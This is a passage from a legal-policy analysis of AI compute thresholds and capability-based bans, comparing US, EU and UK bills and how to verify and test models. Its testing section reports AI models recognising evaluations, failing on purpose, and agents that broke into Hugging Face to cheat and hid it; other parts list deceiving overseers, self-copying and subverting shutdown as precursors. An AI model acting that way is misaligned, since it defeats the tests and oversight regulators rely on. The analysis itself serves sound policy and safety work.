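| Synthetic data | Counts unless public, including rejected samples | Not stated | Not stated |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated |
| Training of a distillation teacher | Excluded | Not stated | Not stated |
| Merged models | Count | Not stated | Not stated |
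| Numerical precision | All operations equal | Integer and floating-point; no weighting | Integer and floating-point; no weighting |
| Permitted error | 30 per cent | None stated | None stated |
| Changes by another company | New duties above one-third of the original compute | Count toward the model, but the company's own status is unclear | Company covered if it "substantially modifies" the system |

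### Who does the measuring

Even a precise counting rule depends on accurate records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. SB 53 does not require a developer to publish its training total. Its transparency reports must include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but each company determines privately whether it has crossed 10^26 operations.

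There are practical reasons for this. The developer has the logs, and it usually treats the model's design and the size of its training data as trade secrets. Many of the machines are also beyond the regulator's reach. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. And when the threshold triggers only a duty to publish a safety plan, a wrong figure may not seem worth an inspection. A ceiling makes inspection more worthwhile, because a company that wants to exceed it has a strong motive to understate its total.

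S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy demand records that an official could use to recalculate total training compute from the model's size. But only developers above 10^26 operations would have to hand them over, so a company that claimed to be below the threshold could also claim that it didn't have to provide records. A law that limits training compute should let officials demand records starting at a lower level, perhaps a tenth of the limit.

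An inspector with that power could compare several kinds of evidence. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Electricity use provides another check. At the earlier figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s use about 10 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days, so a developer that reported only half the chips would have used about twice as much electricity as its report implied.

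These checks have limits. Each cloud company sees only its own part of a run, and its records don't cover chips that the developer owns. Electricity use alone does not show whether a computer is training AI or running a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Counters inside the chips could in principle measure operations directly. The H100 already has some, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use.

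Comparing the two estimates of training compute helps catch mistakes, but a developer that falsifies both consistently will pass. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap between the estimates as evidence of a violation only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. That threshold is far too loose for a ceiling, where a factor of two can separate a legal run from an illegal one. They also suggest investigating models that score unusually well for their reported compute. An efficient developer's models would also score well, so a high score can justify an inspection but not a penalty.

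The most useful evidence may be a plan filed before the run. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator once they have committed the chips and settled the model's design, which usually happens in the last weeks before training. An inspector could then compare the plan with the logs as the run proceeds, so a lying developer would have to keep its story consistent for months. Employees who saw the real figures could report the lie if the law protected them. California may eventually tighten its own test, because from January 2027 a state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered and whether developers can know before they start training whether they are covered.

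### Splitting a run and acting together

A developer could also try to stay below a ceiling by dividing the work. It might train one model across several data centres, pass the weights from company to company, or have subsidiaries train separate parts and merge them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add affiliates together when they measure revenue, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for spending, but neither has a similar rule for compute. The following clause would close the simplest gaps:

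> (a) A model's training compute includes every operation used to train it or any earlier model whose weights it incorporates, whoever performed the operation and wherever they did so. Each operation counts once.
>
> (b) If two or more persons act together to train a model, each is responsible for its total training compute.
>
> (c) A person who obtains a model's weights from another may rely on the other person's written statement of the model's training compute, unless the recipient knows or should know that the statement is false.

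Paragraph (a) makes the location of the chips irrelevant. It also stops the chain of 30 per cent additions, because the third company has to count everything since the first run. Without paragraph (b), which deals with responsibility, a parent company could have one subsidiary train a model to 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another train it further, past the limit, and only the second subsidiary would have broken the law.

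The clause does not add together the training compute of separate models that only work side by side, such as ten models behind a program that sends each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues would not combine those either, because they expect such a group to do little that its best members cannot.

Closing these gaps makes the law less certain for everyone else. Suppose a university downloads a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^23, about a month's work for 200 H100s. The university has crossed a 10^25 ceiling, though it contributed only two per cent of the total. If the original developer never published its figure, the university couldn't have known. Paragraph (c) protects it only if someone has given it a written statement. A statute could require developers to supply one with any weights they release, but that would not solve the problem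 for weights from abroad. Exempting small changes would help, as long as successive exempt changes were still counted together.

Paragraph (b) is even less predictable, because "act together" is a standard. Two companies with a contract to share weights clearly meet it. A cloud company that rents chips to one of them probably shouldn't, and neither should a researcher who publishes a training method that both use. The statute can exclude ordinary sales of computing and the publication of research, but courts will still have to decide questions such as whether a loose group of volunteers who train a model on their own machines are acting together.

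A narrower version would apply only to people who split a training run to evade the limit. American banking law similarly makes it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the report that banks must file above $10,000. This purpose test protects innocent collaborators, but investigators may need months to prove intent, and by then the model may be finished. The statute could therefore use the total in paragraph (a) to decide when training must stop, and reserve the purpose test for punishing those who split a run.

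## How a fixed compute number goes out of date

Even if every developer counts training compute the same way, a compute threshold fixed in statute goes out of date within a few years. Developers train with more compute, so more models exceed the threshold. They also learn to get more capability from each operation, so new models below the threshold can do more than those that were below it when the law passed. A legislature may want to correct for either change, but it would have to raise the threshold for the first and lower it for the second.

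### Larger runs, and more of them

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 90 per cent interval is four to six times a year. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times the threshold in California's law and fifty times the EU's.

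The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At the working speed assumed earlier, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 FLOP in about two days. The performance of AI chips per dollar has also grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. If rental prices fell in step, a run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $140 million today would cost about $42 million in three years, and many more companies could afford it.

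Growth in training compute may slow, because part of it has come from longer runs. Frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, since runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth of five times a year would drop to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster.

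Counting the models above a threshold is harder than measuring the trend. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. By April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), there were about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Those 22 are uncertain because developers often publish too little to calculate a model's training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

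Figures for the end of 2026 and later are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast the totals for the end of 2028.

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
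| Start of 2027 (projection) | Not given | About 30; 10 to 80 in slow and fast scenarios |
| End of 2028 (projection) | 165; 90 per cent interval 103 to 306 | 81; 90 per cent interval 45 to 148 |
| Start of 2030 (projection) | Not given | 235; 61 to 528 in slow and fast scenarios |

The two sets of projections count slightly different things. Epoch AI includes only publicly known models that meet its notability test, and it counts a base model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model. A statute that treated each version as a separate model would cover more models.

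### How quickly training becomes more efficient

Training efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same level of ability with less compute. If a test score took 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has improved by a factor of five. Researchers often estimate the yearly factor by choosing a score, finding the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measuring how fast that compute falls.

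Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, cites three estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold improvement per year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is sixfold, but its estimates for three families of models ranged from one, meaning no improvement, to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's compute figures with a different index of ability and gets about 60. That paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty with the 10^24 limit.

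Anson Ho reviews these studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak because training compute is often unknown, tests soon become too easy to track progress, and developers can train models to do well on them. One of Ho's own studies assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. None of the estimates fully covers improvements in post-training.

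### The drift calculation

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit t years after enactment achieves as much as a run with g^t times the compute would have at enactment. The table applies this to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, using Ho's low, middle and high values for g.

| Years after enactment | g = 2 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
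| 2 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^25 | 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^30 |

At the low rate, it takes three years and four months before a run at the legal limit can match what ten times as much compute could achieve at enactment. It takes one year at the middle rate and about seven months at the high rate. A developer who obeyed a 10^25 ceiling would need between one and five and a half years, depending on g, to match what Grok 4's training compute could achieve at enactment.

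The figures in the bottom right of the table are probably unrealistic. Ho points out that even a tenfold gain each year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, although the two designs are fairly similar. The estimates are more useful for the next year or two than for the next decade.

A ceiling that actually stopped training runs from growing might also go out of date more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, which replaced it, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. In one comparison that Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the measured improvement in efficiency came from using a few such inventions at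 ever larger scales, further improvement would slow once runs stopped growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete.

A drafter who assumes g = 2 because the ceiling will slow research is taking a considerable risk. The experiments behind the first result stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain, and notes that abilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. A national ceiling would also leave foreign developers free to scale up and publish what they learn.

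### Which way the number should move

A ceiling meant to hold ability at a fixed level has to fall as efficiency improves. After t years, it should be the original limit divided by g^t. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would fall after two years to 2.5 × 10^24 at the low rate, 10^23 at the middle rate and 4 × 10^21 at the high rate. GPT-3 used about three times the middle figure in 2020. At the earlier price of two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above that level.

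A falling ceiling therefore works only for a limited time. If a legislature is unwilling to lower the ceiling below 10^24, because universities and ordinary firms train at that scale, a ceiling that starts at 10^25 can hold models' abilities constant for 7 to 40 months. After that, the legislature must accept more capable models, regulate ordinary computing or use another kind of limit.

A trigger meant to cover only a few leading developers has to rise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the 10^26 threshold as one that should go up over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a trigger of 10^26 would have to reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years to keep pace. Over the same period, a ceiling that also started at 10^26 would have fallen to 10^24 at the middle rate, 2,500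 times lower than the trigger.

A statute can keep such a trigger narrow by defining it as a share of the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI found that the number of notable models trained with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute has grown by only about 11 per cent a year, and on that trend there would be 11 such models in 2030. But as with Brundage and colleagues' one-year test, a company would need to know what its rivals had done to tell whether it was covered.

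However, a trigger meant to bring potentially dangerous models to officials' attention should fall over time, for the same reason a ceiling should. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold in response to "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number because they make a smaller run more capable, but cheaper hardware brings more companies over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the regulator cannot handle them all. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues favour raising the threshold to 10^26. That would shorten the list of covered models, but some of those dropped would be at least as capable as the models the Act was written to cover.

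The American bills do not all separate these purposes. The FRONTIER Act allows its threshold to be raised but not lowered. That suits a law about the largest developers, but the same rule applied to a ceiling would prevent it from being lowered when it needs to be. Sanders and Casar's bill has a harder problem because it uses the same number first as a ceiling and then as a trigger for review. If the review should cover only the leading developers, the bill needs two numbers that can be changed independently.

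An early draft of California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a compute threshold that would have adjusted automatically. As Pistillo and Villalobos recount, it would have covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As efficiency improved, the compute needed to qualify would have fallen without official action. But developers would have had to predict test results before training, and the comparison was hypothetical because no known model had crossed 10^26 by the end of 2024. The legislature replaced the clause with fixed numbers before it passed the bill.

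### How smaller models catch up

Efficiency estimates describe the whole field, but some methods let a particular model perform much better than its training compute suggests. The best known is distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and related methods can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. They say that another method, enlarging a finished model and training it further, reduces compute by 20 to 76 per cent compared with training from scratch.

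One proposal would set a threshold ten times lower for models trained with the help of older models. Developers now use a great deal of model-written text in training, so the lower threshold could apply to nearly all of them. A more careful rule would depend on how much the new model gained from the older one, but nobody can determine that from a training log.

Distillation is less of a threat to a compute ceiling than its compute savings suggest. Ho notes that if nobody has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, learning from existing models lets developers reproduce those models' abilities with less compute, but doesn't let them reach higher abilities at 10^25. The danger is that developers could distill more capable models that already exist or are trained abroad.

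Inference compute creates a different gap in a limit on training compute, because a finished model can improve its answers by making many attempts and choosing the best, or by reasoning for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute for each answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that the benefit usually levels off, though it continues for longer in mathematics and coding. Ansari's example is an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it samples repeatedly.

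This substitution makes every answer more expensive, which limits its use in mass-market products. The cost matters less to someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a team searching for one serious flaw in software. The cost is also falling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while the chips' computing capacity grew only 2.6 times.

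Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as a 10^26 FLOP model if it used a thousand times the normal compute per answer. That might work for a threshold that triggers legal duties for a company selling the heavier service. It would make little sense for a ceiling on training, because a customer could turn a lawful model into an unlawful one by using more compute per answer.

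Limits on how people run models could supplement training thresholds. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce such limits, fifteen of which rely on technology that commercial providers already use. But none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove safeguards built into it. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen for models that need closer attention, and add rules for what happens after training.

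### The case for keeping a rough number

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this and still argue, as Belfield does, that capability tests come too late to replace the thresholds. Officials can still use a threshold that is wrong by a factor of three to identify which developers to visit before a training run begins.

The defence also depends on compute tracking ability, which it does within a generation of similar models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found that in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the length of task the models could complete by roughly the same factor. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores also relies on the two being related. But that method has to use reference models of about the same efficiency, so the relationship needs recalibrating as training becomes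 more efficient.

Compute tracks capability less closely across companies. Ho notes that GPT-5, released about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributed to a temporary focus on post-training. It predicted that the next flagship would be larger again. Even if that prediction is right, a compute limit set between the two models' totals would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5. Compute can separate models whose totals differ a hundredfold, but it is a poor guide when they differ fivefold.

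Events in 2026 also show that a small lead in compute may keep a developer ahead for only a short time. Since January, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months in October. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key general tests, though this doesn't show that it had caught up in those cyber abilities.

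Many of these followers have far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At g = 10, a company with a tenth of its rival's training compute would need a year to match the rival's model. The average lag is shorter, which suggests that training runs differ less in size than total budgets do, or that the followers gain a lot from distillation. Either way, a ceiling set just below the leading models might delay an ability by only a few months.

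A threshold that only triggers a review can tolerate much more error. Officials could plausibly review the 30 or so models projected to be above 10^26 at the start of 2027. Whether they could review the 235 projected for 2030 depends on their staff and on how quickly they can clear the easy cases. Models that the threshold misses are the more serious problem, so a review law needs a way to cover models below it. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is under 10^25.

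The claim that large runs are visible holds up well for now, but only for runs near the frontier. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from outside how much compute five leading developers use. These methods reveal the size of a site or a company's total capacity, but they cannot pick out a single run that uses a small share of it. Colossus 2 could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in an afternoon, and an inspector would need the operator's records to know it had happened.

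## Writing a limit on capabilities

A limit on what a system can do applies however little compute the developer used, so it does not loosen as training becomes more efficient. But the legislature has to describe the forbidden ability, and a small change of wording can decide whether the law bans a future system or products already on sale.

### Three definitions of superintelligence

S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as an AI system that can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and has at least the potential to change its own functions in ways that could get around human control. AI that someone could "easily" modify to have all three characteristics also counts. Meeting the definition does not trigger a ban. The Department of Energy would use the definition when advising Congress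 on how close such systems are and what the government could do about them, including nationalisation.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September 2026, used almost the same words about human performance, but it left out autonomy and self-modification and changed "most" to "a broad range". This time a ban depended on the definition. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, they had changed the wording again. Their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

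| | S. 2938 | Summary of 3 September 2026 | Announcement of 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Match or exceed humans | Match or exceed humans | Exceed humans |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that are easy to modify | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Also required | Autonomy and potential self-modification | Nothing | Nothing |
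| Alternative test | None | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Consequence | Study and advice | Ban | Ban |
| Models of late 2026 | Probably outside | Probably inside | Depends on which humans |

Suppose a statute listed 100 fields of mental work, and a model matched people in 25 of them and exceeded them in another 30. It would match or exceed people in 55 fields, which is both "most" and "a broad range". But the wording of 23 September would not cover the model, because it would exceed people in only 30 fields. If the model matched or exceeded people in 30 fields altogether, "a broad range" might still cover it, but "most" would not.

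Removing the words "or tasks" also narrows the ban, because a model can be better than a solicitor at many legal tasks, such as drafting leases, wills and contracts, and still be worse at law as a whole. Dropping the phrase about easy modification would narrow the ban in a less welcome way, because a developer could avoid the ban by leaving out the last stage of training, or by locking an ability behind safeguards that a customer can remove in an afternoon. A drafter who keeps the phrase should replace "easily" with a measure, such as further training that uses no more than one per cent of the model's original compute.

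None of the three definitions specifies which humans the system must match or exceed. The strongest models of late 2026 outperform an ordinary adult at most mental work done at a computer and match or beat many specialists in coding and mathematics, but they are less reliable on long, open-ended projects. The wording of 3 September would cover them on almost any reading. The wording of 23 September would cover them if a court compared them with an ordinary adult, but probably not if it compared them with the best specialist in each field. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but that prediction is safe only if courts choose a demanding comparison.

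MIRI's model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, "all" would exempt a system that was worse than people at even one task. This does little harm in the treaty because its working limits are set in FLOP.

Leaving "superintelligence" undefined would be worse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which may differ from how experts understand them. The ordinary meaning of "superintelligence" is unsettled. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump has directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents,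 a usage that would cover even simple AI systems such as spam filters.

### The power to destroy or disempower humanity

The alternative test in Sanders and Casar's bill does not compare a model with human intelligence, so it could cover a biology model that can design a pandemic pathogen but cannot write a business letter.

The wording of the test also changed. The summary of 3 September included AI able to disempower humanity by "undermining" the US government, which might describe any system that produces effective disinformation. The later announcement mentions only overthrowing the government. It also omits the words "plan and execute", which appear in the description in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Without those words, the test might cover a model that supplies one missing step to human attackers, as well as a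 system that could carry out the whole attack itself.

A British bill relies entirely on a test of this kind. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert, circumvent or "render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This wording avoids any argument about average adults and specialists. However, a powerful hacking tool that helps criminals escape the police could qualify if the damage were serious enough.

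A legal objection to bans defined by their final outcome is that they can't be enforced before the harm occurs. If a statute forbids "whatever leads to human extinction", nobody can prove a violation until extinction has happened. The American and British bills partly avoid this problem because they forbid the ability to cause a catastrophe and apply before anyone uses it. But a regulator still has to prove that the ability exists, and nobody can safely test for it directly. Expert witnesses would have to infer it from lesser abilities that they can test.

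The proposed remedy is to directly ban the lesser abilities that precede dangerous ones. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor the material needed to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount at which it cannot rule out a bomb. Comparable precursors for AI might be the ability to copy itself to new machines without help, acquire money and computing power at scale, or systematically deceive its overseers. Supporters add that companies arrange their affairs to stay just inside a vague prohibition, as they do with tax law, and that legislators will fall back on compute limits if they have no workable capability test.

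But a precise list can leave out things the law was meant to cover. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 identified many rifles by features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers kept selling very similar rifles without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium work well as precursors because every nuclear weapon needs one or the other. Nobody has shown that a dangerous AI system must be able to copy itself, so a law that listed only that ability could miss a system that stayed on its developer's machines and persuaded people to act for it.

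### Precursors in the Sanders and Casar bill

The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

Each of these needs a narrower definition. Almost any language model can deceive a person, for instance by bluffing at poker when a user asks it to. S. 2938 uses a narrower term, "scheming behavior," which covers deception of the system's own designers or operators, such as hiding what it can do. The term depends on what the system does rather than on what it could do. Self-modification is as broad as deception, since a coding agent that edits its own settings file has arguably modified its functions.

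A limit on "uplift" needs a baseline, because even a chemistry textbook helps a weapons designer a little. California's SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such a weapon. It also sets a threshold for harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Those figures make the law's definition of catastrophe much clearer, but a regulator still has to estimate whether a model would contribute to one.

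Accounts of the bill also differ on what the law would do about a dangerous ability. Common Dreams reports a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which would leave the model lawful. In the announcement, Casar said the bill would halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, which would make a model with that capacity unlawful even if nobody used it. Under the earlier summary, the new department would instead supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal is often the more proportionate remedy for a general-purpose model, provided the developer can show that the ability does not return after a little further training.

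The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Taken literally, that includes any good coding assistant. The British bill's precursors are resources that an inspector can measure by "quantity, capacity or throughput". They are easier to check, but a precursor limit on computing power would go out of date like any other compute limit.

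### Ball, Tegmark and the need for a definition

Dean Ball argued against a ban on superintelligence in a 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute had called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely. In Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recording of the debate, Ball says the basic problem is that superintelligence is a nebulous concept and that any statutory definition would ban things people want.

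Ball describes a system that has solved the open problems of mathematics, compressed a century of scientific progress into a decade or less, and become better than anyone at law and coding. It also speeds up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers that worry Tegmark. The 23 September wording might well ban it. Sanders and Casar could answer that they intend to ban it, since Casar says the bill targets AI that builds its own successors. Better drafting cannot settle a disagreement about how dangerous the system would be.

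Ball also fears that legislators would in practice ban the model after next, for example by allowing GPT-6 and forbidding GPT-7. Ball argues that a ban would also hinder research, because finding out whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it. If only an approved group may do so, the ban creates a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments, which could itself be dangerous.

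Tegmark replies that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It can require the developer of any powerful system to show independent experts that the harms are acceptably small, as a drug company does for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tegmark's example is thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States because the FDA had not approved it. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would not stop one that damages kidneys, whereas a duty to measure all side effects could reveal both harms.

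Ball answers that regulators don't usually ask companies to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration requires evidence about parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that an aeroplane will never crash. Ball doubts that anyone can write equivalent standards for a system that does almost everything. Ball also expects such a regulator's remit to expand until companies had to show that a model would not eliminate jobs, which would let established industries block useful technology.

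Tegmark points to nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate this from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable data and would have to rely much more on trials of the whole system. If a model behaves safely in all of n independent trials, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those in the trials.

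Tegmark's approach avoids the hardest definition, but like any permit scheme it needs a clear rule for who must apply, such as a compute trigger. Tegmark's formula, a system that plausible experts think could cause harm, is too loose. As Ball remarks, the approach also turns the ban into a licensing scheme. A legislature that wants to forbid superintelligence regardless of the evidence therefore still has to define it.

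### Who tests, and how hard

A capability limit depends on its tests as much as a compute limit depends on its counting rule. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would offer standardised and classified tests, using attackers with skill "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". Outside assessments would follow only "to the extent feasible". According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes independent verification organisations and would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a statutory basis.

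Developers know their models best, but a ban gives them a strong incentive not to find prohibited capabilities. Private verifiers have a similar conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. A government laboratory has less of a conflict but needs funding. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the renamed federal centre's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. That is about seven per cent of the earlier cost estimate for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP.

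The result also depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a one per cent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. The chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 independent attempts and over 99 per cent in 500. A statute or regulation should therefore set the number of attempts, the computing power for each and the tools the model may use. Testers also need a version without safeguards and permission to fine-tune it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the developer has hidden it.

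Chance can also put a model on the wrong side of the pass mark, especially in a short test. If a test has 100 independent tasks and a pass mark of 50, a model that can do 45 per cent of such tasks will pass nearly one time in five, and a model that can do 55 per cent will fail about one time in seven. With 1,000 tasks and the same 50 per cent pass mark, each error occurs about once in a thousand tests. Longer tests cost more, but a wrong result under a ban could close a product line or let a forbidden system through.

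Testers who examine a saved copy before post-training will probably underestimate the finished model, so they should give the copy some brief post-training first. Because the developer already holds the weights when a test result arrives, the law should also set a score below the banned level at which the developer must pause and call in the regulator. If the ban applied at 50 per cent, for example, the pause might begin at 30. The gap has to be larger than the improvement the model is likely to make before its next test. Testing should also come before internal use, because S. 2938 counts a system as deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody.

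Even a well-designed test can give the wrong result if the model recognises it. Evaluators found in 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested, and a model that does may behave more cautiously than in ordinary use or fail on purpose. A high score can also be false, because models can cheat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide the cheating. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. S. 2938 provides for blind evaluations, which hide the developer's name from the testers but don't prevent the model from recognising the test. Testers can make the tasks resemble real work and check the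 model's logs, though neither method is certain to succeed.

Tests also lag behind new abilities. A test can no longer distinguish among the leading models once they all score close to 100 per cent, and an ability that nobody anticipated has no test. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament in November 2026 that the AI Security Institute believes, though it is not certain, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

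### Tying the definition to the tests

A drafter can combine a general definition, which covers abilities that nobody has thought of testing, with named tests that give developers notice:

> (a) No person may train or operate an AI system that outperforms the median specialist in more than half of the fields in the Schedule.
>
> (b) The regulator shall presume that a system exceeds this limit if it reaches the pass mark in more than half of those fields, or if its developer has not completed the tests in the Schedule.
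>
> (c) The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the tests overstate what the system can do.
>
> (d) A score below the pass mark does not prove that the system is lawful.

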